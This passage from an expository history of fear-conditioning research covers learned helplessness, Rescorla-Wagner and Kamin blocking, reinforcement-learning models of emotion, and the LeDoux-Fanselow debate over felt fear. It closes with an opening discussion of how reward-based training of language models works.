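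The dogs ran about frantically before they gave up, so calling passivity the "default" doesn't mean that it comes first. The revision also doesn't explain all of the 1967 results. Of the six yoked dogs that failed nine or ten times, five failed on every trial when tested again a week later, long after a temporary change in serotonin neurons should have passed. Seligman and Maier suggested at the time that the shuttle box had come to arouse the emotional state produced by the shocks. If so, those dogs learned part of their passivity through classical conditioning.

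Recent reviews haven't settled on one account of helplessness. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025) still describes it as learned from repeated failure to escape, while *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) uses the prefrontal experiments to explain why controllable stress does little harm.

### What an animal learns about its own control

Behaviorists had mostly explained operant learning by what follows a response. Both versions of the theory implied that a theory of conditioning must also include what happens when the animal doesn't respond. Without comparing the two, an animal couldn't tell whether its response ended a shock or the shock just happened to end afterward. This comparison is the operant counterpart of the discovery that a tone becomes frightening only if shocks are more common with it than without it.

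Control also affects the emotions that shocks produce. Rats that had been able to end earlier shocks later showed less fear of signals for shock than rats that had not, and their fear extinguished faster. Controllable shocks were still stressful, however. Stress hormones rose equally in both groups, and both lost some of their preference for sugar water.

Successful escape doesn't always protect an animal. Rats can learn a response as a habit or in a goal-directed way, depending on how much the response changes the outcome, and each kind of learning uses a different brain circuit. When experimenters blocked the goal-directed circuit in male rats, the rats could still turn the wheel but were no longer protected. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males but mostly used the habit circuit, and control didn't protect them. When experimenters blocked certain dopamine receptors in the females'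 prefrontal cortex, the females relied more on the goal-directed circuit, and control then protected them too.

In people, perceived control may matter independently of actual control. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (2025) found that people's sense of control helped predict their emotional reactions to unpleasant events, even after accounting for their actual control.

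## 1968–2018: From conditioning theory to reinforcement learning

An animal's fear of a signal depends on more than whether the signal has been paired with pain. Watson and Mowrer had assumed that such pairing was enough, but in the late 1960s Robert Rescorla and Leon Kamin paired signals with shocks many times and produced little or no fear of the signals. In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule to explain such results. The rule later influenced reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Some researchers now use quantities in these programs to define joy, distress, hope and fear.

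### Pairings that produce no fear

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, trained 24 rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and gave them five two-hour sessions with twelve two-minute tones each. Eight rats received 12 shocks per session at random times, so a shock was equally likely at any moment, whether or not a tone was playing. Another eight had the same schedule, but Rescorla left out every shock that fell outside a tone, which left about 2.4 shocks per session. Both groups therefore had the same average number of tone-shock pairings.

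Rescorla then put the lever back and played the tone without shocks. The rats that had received shocks only during tones pressed much less when they heard it. The rats that had received shocks at random pressed about as much as usual, a suppression ratio near 0.50. The last eight rats had received only 2.4 shocks per session, also at random times, and the tone had little effect on them either, so the total number of shocks can't explain the difference.

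In a second experiment, Rescorla gave 80 rats different chances of shock with and without the tone. Some had a 40% chance of a shock in every two minutes, whether or not the tone was on. They would have had about 24 shocks during tones over all their training, but the tone hardly affected their pressing. Others had a 10% chance during the tone and none at other times. They would have had only about six shocks during tones, yet the tone suppressed their pressing considerably more. Suppression depended on the contingency, which is how much more likely a shock was with the tone than without it.

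A tone can also become a signal of safety. In *Conditioned Inhibition of Fear Resulting from Negative CS-US Contingencies* (1969), Rescorla gave rats shocks at random times except during a tone and for two minutes after it. He then taught them that a flashing light signaled shock. The light alone stopped nearly all pressing, but the rats pressed more when the tone accompanied it, especially if shocks had been frequent outside the tone. This is evidence that shocks between tones do more than teach rats to ignore the tone, because a tone they ignored would not have reduced their fear of the light.

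### Kamin's blocked light

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Kamin reported another case in which pairing was not enough. He also measured fear by conditioned suppression. He first paired a noise with shock, then paired the noise and a light together with shock, and finally presented the light alone. Rats that had already learned about the noise showed almost no fear of the light.

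| Training before the test | Median suppression ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, 16 trials; then both together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise only, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Noise, 4 trials; then both together, 8 trials | 0.26 |
| Noise, 16 trials; then both together with a stronger shock, 8 trials | 0.14 |

This effect is known as blocking. The rats with 16 noise trials had experienced the light before shock eight times, but they reacted to it like rats that had never experienced the two together. In a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin reports that blocking persisted after 24 trials with both signals, and that prior learning about the light likewise blocked learning about the noise.

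Kamin's data showed that the rats noticed the light, refuting his first guess that they were too occupied with the noise to do so. When he first added the light, 106 of 153 rats became less suppressed than on the previous trial, and only 17 became more suppressed. If he left out the shock, rats began to respond differently to the noise with the light than to the noise alone after just one trial.

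He proposed instead that a shock must surprise an animal before the animal will do the "mental work" of connecting it with what came before. After 16 trials, the noise had made the shock predictable, so the rats had no reason to learn about the light. When the shock suddenly increased from 1 to 4 milliamperes, it was surprising again, and the rats did learn about the light. The stronger shock alone can't explain this, because rats that received it from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36.

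### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner turned surprise into a quantity. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* gives a slightly simplified version of their rule, which amounts to this:

**change in V(cue) = η × (r − ΣV)**

V(cue) is how strongly one cue, such as the noise, predicts the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present on that trial. The outcome, r, is 1 if the usual shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rate, η (eta), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single trial changes the prediction. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. A trial changes V only for the cues that are present.

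Blocking follows from this rule. After enough noise trials, V(noise) is about 1. When Kamin adds the light, V(light) is 0, so the total prediction is 1 + 0 = 1. The shock gives r = 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and V(light) stays at 0 however often he repeats the trial. If he then strengthens the shock so that r is 2, the error on the next trial is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, V(light) rises by 0.5.

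The rule also explains Rescorla's results with random shocks if the box counts as a cue. The box is always there, so shocks between tones make it a predictor of shock. When the tone sounds, the box already predicts as many shocks as the rat will get, so it blocks learning about the tone much as the noise blocked learning about the light.

A less obvious prediction is that further pairings of cues with an outcome can make an animal expect that outcome less. Suppose two cues have been separately paired with food until each has a value of 1. If the experimenter then presents them together with the usual amount of food, the total prediction is 2 and the error is 1 − 2 = −1, so both values should fall. Rescorla confirmed this in 1970.

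Other results don't fit the rule. If a cue appears many times with nothing after it, its value starts at 0, the outcome is 0, and the rule implies that the animal learns nothing. But later learning about the cue is slower (latent inhibition), so the animal must have learned something. Animals also revise their responses to cues that are absent. After two cues have signaled an outcome together, training with one alone can reduce the response to the other. Later models handle these cases by representing the animal's uncertainty about each cue.

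Rescorla argued in *Pavlovian Conditioning* in 1988 that psychologists should stop describing conditioning as the transfer of a reflex from one stimulus to another. He compared an animal in these experiments to a scientist looking for the cause of an event. The comparison helps people remember the results, but animals could learn this way without such reasoning, because the Rescorla–Wagner rule needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

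### Predicting what comes later

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as one event with one outcome. It can't explain why a light becomes frightening when it comes before a tone that already signals shock, even though the light itself never comes before a shock. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which corrects predictions from one moment to the next without waiting for the final outcome. The learner estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward it expects from then on. A shock counts as a negative reward. The prediction error is

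**δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)**

Here δ (delta) is the error, and r is the reward that arrives as the learner moves from one situation to the next. V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it enters. The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. After each step, V(now) changes by ηδ.

If a patient expects routine test results and the clinic calls to ask her to come in at once, nothing bad has happened yet, so r is 0, but her prospects look worse than they did a minute ago, and the error is negative. Similarly, if the tone has a value of −8 and the frightening light starts at 0, the error the first time the light leads to the tone is 0 + (−8) − 0 = −8, without discounting. The light takes on a negative value even though no shock follows. Its value eventually fades if the shock never returns,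 because the tone's value fades. If γ is 0, only the immediate outcome counts, and the method reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The best-known biological evidence for such an error signal comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) describes substantial evidence that short bursts of activity in these neurons resemble δ when animals learn about rewards. The evidence on threats is less clear, partly because many of the same neurons also respond to signals of unpleasant events.

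### Actor and critic

A rat that can predict a shock still has to learn what to do about it. The actor-critic method, which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published in an early form in 1983, divides prediction and action between two parts of a program. The critic learns the value of each situation. The actor stores a preference for each possible action and chooses actions with higher preferences more often. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. Both parts learn from the same δ. If an action leads to something better than the critic predicted, the critic raises its estimate and the actor raises its preference for that action. Engineers have since used related methods to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

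The arrangement resembles Mowrer's two kinds of learning, one for emotions and one for actions. Tiago Maia worked out the resemblance in 2010. The critic gives a warning signal a negative value, much as Mowrer's animals learn to fear it by classical conditioning. When the animal jumps and no shock comes, the outcome is better than the critic predicted. This positive error strengthens jumping, much as a drop in fear does in Mowrer's theory. Lewon and Domjan note that Mowrer's basic ideas still guide research on avoidance.

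In Mowrer's theory, a practiced animal jumps out of fear, whereas in the actor-critic method it jumps because of a stored preference that only a prediction error can change.

Suppose, for example, that the learning rate is 0.5, with no discounting. A shock is worth −10 and safety is worth 0. The rat gets shocked on the first two trials and jumps in time on the rest.

| Trial | Outcome | Error | Signal's value afterward | Preference for jumping afterward |
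|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shock | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | Shock | −5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Jump, no shock | +7.5 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | Jump, no shock | +3.75 | −1.88 | 5.63 |
| 5 | Jump, no shock | +1.88 | −0.94 | 6.56 |
| 6 | Jump, no shock | +0.94 | −0.47 | 7.03 |

On trial 3, the critic predicts −7.5 and the rat gets 0, so the error is 0 − (−7.5) = +7.5. Half of this is added to the signal's value and half to the preference for jumping. The error shrinks with each later jump, so the value levels off at 0 and the preference at 7.5. The learned threat has faded, but the habit remains because safety is never worse than the critic predicts and so never produces a negative error. As long as the rat always jumps, this is true even if the shock is turned off.

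Solomon's dogs behaved much like this, continuing to jump after their signs of fear had gone. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* also connects such models with Seligman and Johnston's expectancy theory, because the actor learns to choose responses by their long-term results. But the simplest actor stores only a preference, not an expectation that a shock will come if it stays put.

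### Where the simple model fails

The example makes avoidance too persistent. Many animals trained with milder shocks eventually stop jumping, and the example ignores the effort that jumping takes. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, modeled avoidance that carries a small penalty, and it continued for many trials without shock before it declined. In the worked example, a penalty for jumping would gradually make the signal's value slightly negative again. If the rat then stayed put and no shock came, it would save the effort, and the outcome would be slightly better than the critic's prediction. Each time this happened, the rat's preference for staying put would rise slightly.

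The model accounts less well for the effect of control. The critic in the example learns only from what follows the signal, so with the same signals and shocks, its estimate should be the same whether or not the rat can prevent the shock. But control did affect fear in Starr and Mineka's paired rats. Lloyd and Dayan acknowledge that actor-critic accounts haven't fully incorporated control.

They also point out that these accounts mostly ignore inborn defenses. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys reacted to shock by pulling at the leash on their collars, even though this made the next shock come sooner. The monkeys apparently couldn't stop. An ordinary actor would learn to pull less, since the outcome was worse than expected.

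Animals also sometimes act on what they know about an outcome, not just on a stored preference. Lloyd and Dayan describe a study in which rats received shocks together with a painkiller and afterward worked less to avoid shock. The simplest actor wouldn't change its behavior until it had acted again and encountered new prediction errors. Explaining such results requires model-based learning, in which the learner builds a model of its world and uses it to predict outcomes. The simple actor-critic method is model-free because it uses only stored values and preferences.

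People clearly do some of this looking ahead. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a socially anxious patient they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed everyone who went in was very well dressed. As an experiment, she stood out of sight outside one for an hour and noted what people wore. Most were dressed casually. She said this alone gave her the courage to start going in. She had changed her estimate of what would happen inside before she went in.

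### Emotions as values and errors

In 2015, Joost Broekens and two colleagues proposed that a learning program's value and error signals correspond to emotions. In their model, a positive error is joy and a negative error is distress. A situation with a positive value produces hope, and one with a negative value produces fear. When they tested this in simulated agents, the signals changed over time somewhat as emotions do. For example, the joy signal from a repeated reward faded as the agent learned to predict it.

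Mowrer's four states correspond fairly well to these quantities. Fear and hope depend on what a signal predicts, like the critic's values, while relief and disappointment occur when the expected event doesn't come, like errors. But the 2015 model doesn't separate relief from joy. On trial 3 of the worked example, the rat avoids a shock and the error is +7.5. The error would be the same for someone who expected nothing and received a gift worth 7.5. To distinguish the two cases, the model would have to include what the learner expected beforehand, as Mowrer's does.

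The newer model also avoids Mowrer's awkward definition of hope as a drop in fear. In it, a sound that signals food has a positive value even if the animal was never afraid.

Using the sign of a value to separate hope from fear causes a different problem, because the zero point can be arbitrary. Suppose an agent runs indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, and its designer adds 1 to every reward. Every value then rises by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A situation worth −5 is now worth +5, so the agent's fear has become hope. This seems strange, because the agent ranks its options as before and, once the values have adjusted, makes the same prediction errors.

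Later versions rely more on errors. In 2016, Thomas Moerland, Broekens and Catholijn Jonker gave agents a model of their world so that they could anticipate possible gains and losses. Hope and fear came from these anticipated changes. In 2018, Broekens extended the idea and argued that all emotions are manifestations of this kind of error assessment.

This answers the common objection that a value is just a number, whereas fear is usually fear of something. A value of −7.5 could stand for an expected shock, a lost game or an insult. An agent that looks ahead can identify the future event responsible for the number, so its fear has an object in at least a minimal sense. Looking ahead also helps explain why the dogs panicked when Solomon's group stopped them from jumping. In the simple model, the signal's value has returned nearly to 0, so a blocked dog should stay calm until it gets another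 shock. But a dog that can anticipate what will happen if it can't jump has a reason to be afraid at once.

The objection that fear also prepares the body is harder to answer. A frightened rat freezes or runs, its heart rate changes, and it startles more at a sudden noise. None of this follows from a negative number. Supporters can reply that the models explain what sets off an emotion and how it helps an animal adapt, and that different bodies may express the same signal differently. This reply is reasonable if value and error signals are claimed to be part of emotion, but less convincing if they are claimed to be all of it, since the rat's particular reactions are much of what a theory of fear has to explain.

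Emotions also affect many things at once, as Skinner emphasized. In the worked example, however, the signal's value only helps to calculate the next error. Designers can give such signals wider effects. In a 2018 survey of emotion in reinforcement learning, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker described agents whose emotion signals changed their rewards, their choice of actions or how much they explored. In other agents, the signal was labeled as an emotion such as fear but had no effect on learning or behavior.

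## 1996–2026: LeDoux's separation of threat responses from felt fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent years working out how a tone that signals shock makes a rat freeze. In *The Emotional Brain* (1996) and elsewhere, he called the circuit responsible the fear system. He didn't think this circuit produced the conscious feeling of fear, but the name led many people to assume it did. In 2014, LeDoux called the name a mistake and proposed keeping the word "fear" for the feeling and renaming fear conditioning "threat conditioning." Similarly, a programmer can label a number "fear" without showing that the program feels afraid.

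LeDoux's distinction matters for evidence as well as terminology. If he is right, freezing is poor evidence of what a rat feels, and sweating or a racing heart is not much better evidence of what a person feels.

### How a tone makes a rat freeze

The circuit runs through the amygdala, which consists of several clusters of neurons called nuclei. When an experimenter pairs a tone with a shock, it works roughly like this:

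1. Signals from both the tone and the shock reach the lateral nucleus. Before training, the tone excites the neurons there only weakly.
2. During a pairing, the shock strongly excites neurons that the tone is exciting weakly. This strengthens the connections that carry the tone's signal, and the neurons then make proteins that turn the temporary change into a lasting memory.
3. When the tone next sounds alone, it excites the lateral nucleus much more, and the activity spreads to the central nucleus.
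4. The central nucleus sends signals to other areas that make the rat freeze, change its heart rate and blood pressure, release stress hormones and raise the general level of arousal in its brain.

Damage can remove one of these outputs and leave another. Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, cite experiments in which damage to the hypothalamus disrupted the bodily changes but not the freezing, and damage to the periaqueductal gray did the reverse. Learned actions such as avoidance depend on another route, from the lateral nucleus through the basal nucleus to the nucleus accumbens, an area also involved in reward.

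These steps explain the rat's freezing without assuming that it feels anything. The rat might still feel something, because activity somewhere in the circuit might produce a feeling, or even be one. To argue that the feeling comes from outside this circuit, LeDoux needed evidence from people, who can report what they feel.

### Threats, survival circuits and soup

LeDoux considered returning to Pavlov's term, defense conditioning, but preferred "threat" because the tone doesn't simply produce the same reaction as the shock. A rat jumps or runs when shocked but freezes when it hears the tone, so he thought the tone's meaning had changed. He defined a threat as a stimulus that elicits defensive responses, and an observer can check whether it does without knowing what the animal feels.

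LeDoux also renamed the circuit a defensive survival circuit. Other survival circuits control feeding, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He wrote in *Feelings* (2015) that even bacteria have to detect danger and take in nutrients, and he concluded that these functions don't exist to make feelings. This is a good reason not to infer a feeling from a defensive response alone, but a weaker reason to think that the mammalian circuit plays no direct part in feeling, since evolution often gives an old structure a new use.

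In LeDoux's theory, a person feels fear when attention brings information about a threat into working memory, which holds information in mind for use. This process mostly involves the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which also support awareness of things that aren't emotional. LeDoux compares fear to soup. Onions, carrots and chicken can go into many dishes, and none of them is soup by itself. A pounding heart, an aroused brain, memories and thoughts about the future can all contribute to fear, but none is fear by itself or essential to it. A person can therefore be afraid of being late or of leading a meaningless life, although no survival circuit evolved to deal with either.

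The theory draws partly on LeDoux's work in the 1970s with Michael Gazzaniga on patients whose surgeons had disconnected their brain hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In one test, LeDoux and Gazzaniga showed a snow scene to a man's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controlled, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it made up a plausible reason.

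By the same reasoning, a woman who says she jumped back from a snake because she was afraid may have begun to jump before she felt anything. The split-brain patients show that such explanations can be wrong, but they don't show how often they are wrong in people with intact brains.

### Reactions without fear, and fear without an amygdala

In Bechara's often-cited study, a patient with amygdala damage could describe the pairing but didn't react to the signal, while a patient with hippocampal damage reacted to the signal but couldn't describe the pairing. These results separate the reaction from knowledge of the pairing, but not from felt fear, because someone can know that a shock is coming and stay calm.

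Experiments with hidden threats come closer. Researchers show a threatening picture for perhaps a few hundredths of a second, then immediately cover it with another image, a technique called backward masking. The picture can activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions in people who are unaware of seeing it. In one study, participants reported no particular feeling even when the experimenters told them to look for one. People with blindsight, who can't consciously see part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex, also react to threats shown there without reporting fear.

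Michael Fanselow, who studies defensive behavior in rats, thinks a single system can explain these results. He and Zachary Pennington argue that one central fear generator produces the bodily reactions, the behavior and the feeling, but that the feeling may need a stronger signal. A faint threat could then make someone sweat without feeling afraid. They add that if there were two systems, felt fear should sometimes occur without any bodily or behavioral reaction, and they know of no such case. This is a fair challenge. LeDoux has said that memory can fill in for missing bodily reactions, but a clear example of strong fear without them would be much better evidence for two systems.

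Both sides also claim support from a patient known as S.M., whose amygdala is damaged in both hemispheres. Researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear, and questionnaires and three months of reports from her daily life showed little more. But she panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation.

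LeDoux thinks the panic shows that a person can feel fear without an amygdala. Fanselow and Pennington reply that S.M. had neither the feelings nor the reactions with the snakes, but had both with the carbon dioxide, as one would expect if they share a source. They think the amygdala is only part of that source. In their view, the periaqueductal gray, which was intact in S.M., handles the most immediate dangers.

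Her case counts against the simple idea that all fear comes from the amygdala, but it doesn't show which of the two theories is right. LeDoux can explain her calm around snakes by saying that her cortex no longer received the arousal and bodily feedback that normally contribute to fear, and Fanselow can attribute her panic to a second part of the generator.

### Can people learn a threat without noticing it?

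A hidden picture can trigger a learned reaction, but it is harder to show that people can learn the reaction without noticing which signal comes before the shock. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, examined 41 studies of this question and found no convincing evidence that people can. Studies with better methods were less likely to find such learning, and the published results showed signs that studies with negative findings had not been published.

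Some of the problems are easy to overlook. Experimenters usually avoid giving the same kind of trial more than twice in a row. A participant who notices this can guess that a shock is more likely after a trial without one, even without making out the pictures. The definition of "unaware" also matters. In a 2010 study, Douglas Schultz and Fred Helmstetter had people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected the unpleasant event. A participant counted as aware only after rating the signal for that event at least 75 and the other signal at most 25. By this standard, eight of the ten participants in one condition were "unaware". With a cutoff of 50 for both signals, only four would have been.

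In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) repeated that study, in which unaware participants had reportedly shown conditioned changes in skin conductance. They found such changes in the 16 people who were aware of the pairing but not in the 18 who weren't. They concluded that startle, unlike skin conductance, could be conditioned without awareness. However, Mertens and Engelhard found no measure or type of signal that gave consistent evidence of unaware learning across studies.

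The most recent results still conflict. In *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Yuri Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) played 81 people the names of animals or clothes, each followed by a vibration on one hand. At first, animal names always preceded a vibration on one hand and clothing names a vibration on the other. Later, half the trials broke this rule, and a loud noise followed the vibration on those trials. In interviews afterward, 50 participants could state this relationship and 31 couldn't. Only the first group's brain activity differed between vibrations that came before the loud noise and those that didn't.

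That result is less general than it sounds. The clearest difference came from an exploratory analysis, and another was not significant across the electrodes the researchers had chosen in advance. They didn't measure skin conductance or startle. The pairing was also much more complicated than a tone followed by a shock, because neither the word nor the vibration predicted anything alone. Learning a simpler pairing might not require awareness.

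*Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025) reports that young people who seemed unaware of the pairing of signal and unpleasant event still distinguished the threatening signal from the safe one, though less well than the other participants. The researchers couldn't tell whether they had learned the pairing without awareness or just had trouble describing it. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports unconscious learning that appeared within a few trials and faded quickly once the unpleasant event stopped. If this pattern is typical, experiments that average over many trials could miss unconscious learning.

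LeDoux cited conditioning without awareness in 2014, so doubts about it weaken part of his case but don't refute his main claim. Knowing that a tone comes before a shock is different from feeling afraid of the tone. People might need that knowledge to learn the reaction, yet still have the reaction without feeling afraid.

### One system or two

Fanselow defines fear by what it does. He thinks it evolved mainly to protect animals from predators, and that an animal's response depends on how close the danger is. A distant or possible threat produces anxiety, a detected threat produces fear, and an attack produces panic. Each stage has its own typical behavior and depends on somewhat different parts of the brain.

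In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, a 2019 exchange that Dean Mobbs led among six researchers, Fanselow argued that an animal has no time to deliberate when a predator appears. This is a good argument against waiting for a conscious feeling before freezing, and LeDoux agrees with it. Fanselow also argued that a feeling of fear must lead to some change in action, because evolution would otherwise have eliminated something that uses energy and does nothing. This is more of a problem for LeDoux, but he can answer that felt fear helps people plan for later dangers, even if it doesn't start the first reaction.

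Fanselow and Pennington also point out that feelings and bodily reactions tend to rise together as danger increases and fall together during extinction. The match is imperfect, as clinicians found when patients' fear and avoidance changed at different speeds, but Fanselow and Pennington attribute some of the mismatch to measurement error. The correlation is compatible with either theory, because two systems that respond to the same threat would also tend to rise and fall together, especially if they influence each other, as LeDoux thinks they do.

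Jaak Panksepp, whose work LeDoux often criticizes, held that a system beneath the cortex produces both defensive behavior and the feeling of fear, and that humans share this system with other mammals. If he was right, researchers could find the source of human fear by studying frightened animals. The similarity between species supports his view that the defensive circuit is old and widely shared. But LeDoux disputes that the feeling comes from the same circuit, and similar behavior can't show whether it does. He allows that animals may feel fear, but thinks scientists can't find out, because animals can respond only nonverbally, and people can respond nonverbally to things they aren't aware of.

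### The same word for different things

Ralph Adolphs, another participant in the 2019 exchange, accepts LeDoux's distinction but disagrees with him about what to call "fear". He uses the word for a state that a threat produces and that explains the threat's many effects on attention, memory and behavior. The state lasts for a while after the threat, varies in strength and can spread to new situations, which distinguishes it from a reflex. He treats whether it comes with a conscious feeling as a separate question, on which he is agnostic. He thinks a mouse can be in this state even though it has no concept of fear and can't describe it.

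Adolphs also argues for treating people and animals alike. We judge whether other people are afraid by what they say and do, and speech is a kind of behavior, so he thinks it is inconsistent to accept behavior as evidence of fear in people but not in mice. This argument works well for the state he has in mind but less well for the feeling, because a person can describe the feeling itself, while from freezing we can infer only that something made the mouse freeze.

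Much of the disagreement between Adolphs and LeDoux is therefore about vocabulary. LeDoux said this of the exchange in general, and added that vocabulary matters because it affects what other people conclude from the research. Adolphs could reply that the term "threat conditioning" also has a disadvantage, because it does not name the state that connects freezing, startle and avoidance. LeDoux does call the overall condition of a threatened animal a defensive organismic state, but he thinks it mostly results from the separate reactions and is unsure whether it causes anything itself.

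Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with both men about the brain. In her theory, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need to do and what it will sense as a result, based on similar past experiences. An instance of fear is a prediction of this kind that serves to protect the animal. It needn't involve any particular behavior, since people in danger sometimes laugh or even fall asleep. She also doesn't think freezing has one dedicated circuit, because the brain can produce the same action in different ways.

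Barrett and LeDoux agree that the brain assembles felt fear from more general ingredients. But LeDoux still relies on inherited defensive circuits to explain freezing, and Barrett thinks it is a mistake to look for such simple circuits. She also warns that a scientist who calls a freezing rat afraid has inferred the fear, not observed it. Adolphs objects that her theory leaves no objective way to decide whether an animal is in an emotional state. She would answer that a state is fear if it serves to protect the animal, but it is also hard to judge what a brain is trying to achieve. The damage experiments fit LeDoux's and Fanselow's views better, since injuring one small area can reliably abolish freezing. Barrett's account better explains why frightened people behave so differently from one another.

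### What it means for treatment

In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), LeDoux and Pine blamed the disappointing progress in treating anxiety partly on confusion between feelings and reactions. Rats and mice avoid bright, open places, where a predator could see them. If a drug makes them spend more time there, researchers treat it as a candidate for relieving anxiety in people. But if behavior and feelings come from different systems, the drug may make a patient less avoidant without making her feel much better.

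Their main example is a group of drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which is involved in stress. Over 20 years of research, these drugs made animals less defensive but did little for patients, even though they reached the right receptors. The two-system view predicts this result, but so do other explanations, such as a difference between species or between a rat's brief stress and a patient's long illness.

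Fanselow and Pennington point instead to successes such as benzodiazepines, tranquilizers that reduce defensive behavior in animals and fear in people. They also mention D-cycloserine, a drug that helps extinction in animals and that therapists have tried alongside exposure therapy. LeDoux and Pine cite the same drug as a disappointment because the combined results of the first 21 studies showed no overall benefit. They note that even when a drug relieves anxiety, it may do so by blunting emotions in general.

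LeDoux and Pine suggest choosing treatment according to which system is causing a patient's problem. Someone who startles and avoids things excessively might need medication or exposure, while someone who mainly suffers from frightening thoughts might do better with therapy that helps reinterpret them. They also suggest showing patients pictures of what they fear too briefly for them to notice, which could spare them distress. This would require people to learn without awareness, and the evidence that they can is some of the weakest in the debate.

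Fanselow and Pennington worry that the two-system view would make animal research irrelevant to patients and force psychiatry to depend on what people say. A soldier may play down his fear, someone who wants a prescription may exaggerate it, and young children may not be able to describe it. Self-reports do have these problems, but LeDoux and Pine don't propose to rely on self-reports alone. They expect animal research to keep explaining defensive symptoms. Patients also usually seek help because of how they feel, so a treatment that ignored their reports could miss its purpose.

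### Mowrer, Skinner and Watson

LeDoux's critique most undermines Mowrer's claim that some degree of consciously felt fear must always cause an animal's avoidance. If people can react to threats they haven't noticed, "always" looks too strong. But the best human evidence concerns quick bodily reactions, and avoidance is a learned action that uses a partly different route through the brain.

*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (Badarnee, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on avoidance. Some rats freeze so much that they fail to avoid shock. Damaging the central nucleus lets these rats avoid it, but makes no difference to rats that already avoid well. If a single state of fear caused both freezing and avoidance, damage that reduces freezing would not obviously improve avoidance.

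In one experiment, people in a brain scanner steered through a computer maze to escape a virtual predator that could give them shocks. They reported little distress while getting away. Panic was highest and steering errors were more common when they were about to be caught. Strong felt fear therefore seems unnecessary for successful avoidance and may interfere with it. Mowrer could still say that a little fear was present throughout, and in another study avoidance performance rose with anxiety.

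The rest of Mowrer's theory doesn't depend on felt fear, since the end of a threatening signal could reinforce avoidance whether or not the animal feels anything. Badarnee and colleagues describe dopamine signals when expected harm doesn't occur, and suggest that the pleasantness of relief reflects these signals. Their account resembles Mowrer's account of relief, although avoidance no longer seems to depend on safety signals after long training.

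LeDoux's separation leaves Skinner's account of emotion as a predisposition largely untouched, because Skinner never claimed that it explained feelings. LeDoux also shares Skinner's view that a feeling and the accompanying behavior have a common cause, since he thinks that felt fear and defensive reactions are separate results of detecting a threat. But LeDoux looks for the mechanism inside the brain, which Skinner thought unnecessary, and he allows that felt fear can guide later decisions. Someone who remembers being terrified on a mountain road may choose another route next time.

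Watson's claim that conditioning can attach fear reactions to new things also survives, because LeDoux objects only to inferring a feeling from those reactions. LeDoux wrote in 2014 that infants can react emotionally long before they can feel emotion. If so, Little Albert might have cried at the rat without feeling afraid. Two years later, he and Pine wrote instead that infants react long before they *report* emotions, which is a safer claim because an 11-month-old can't say what he feels.

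## 2017–2026: Whether reward-based training of language models is conditioning

Unlike Little Albert, a language model can write "I'm afraid", but it learned English from people who were sometimes afraid, so the sentence alone is weak evidence about the model. Its training is easier to study because engineers can record every step. Part of that training uses rewards, and words such as "reinforcement" make it sound like Skinner's experiments with pigeons.

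### From text to rewards

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the usual order of training:

1. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The training software adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable.
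2. In supervised fine-tuning, which is optional, the software makes the same kind of adjustment using chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. The model learns to imitate them.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Something scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Only the third stage could be operant conditioning. In the first two, the software compares the model's predictions with text that already exists, so the model never does anything that could have a consequence.

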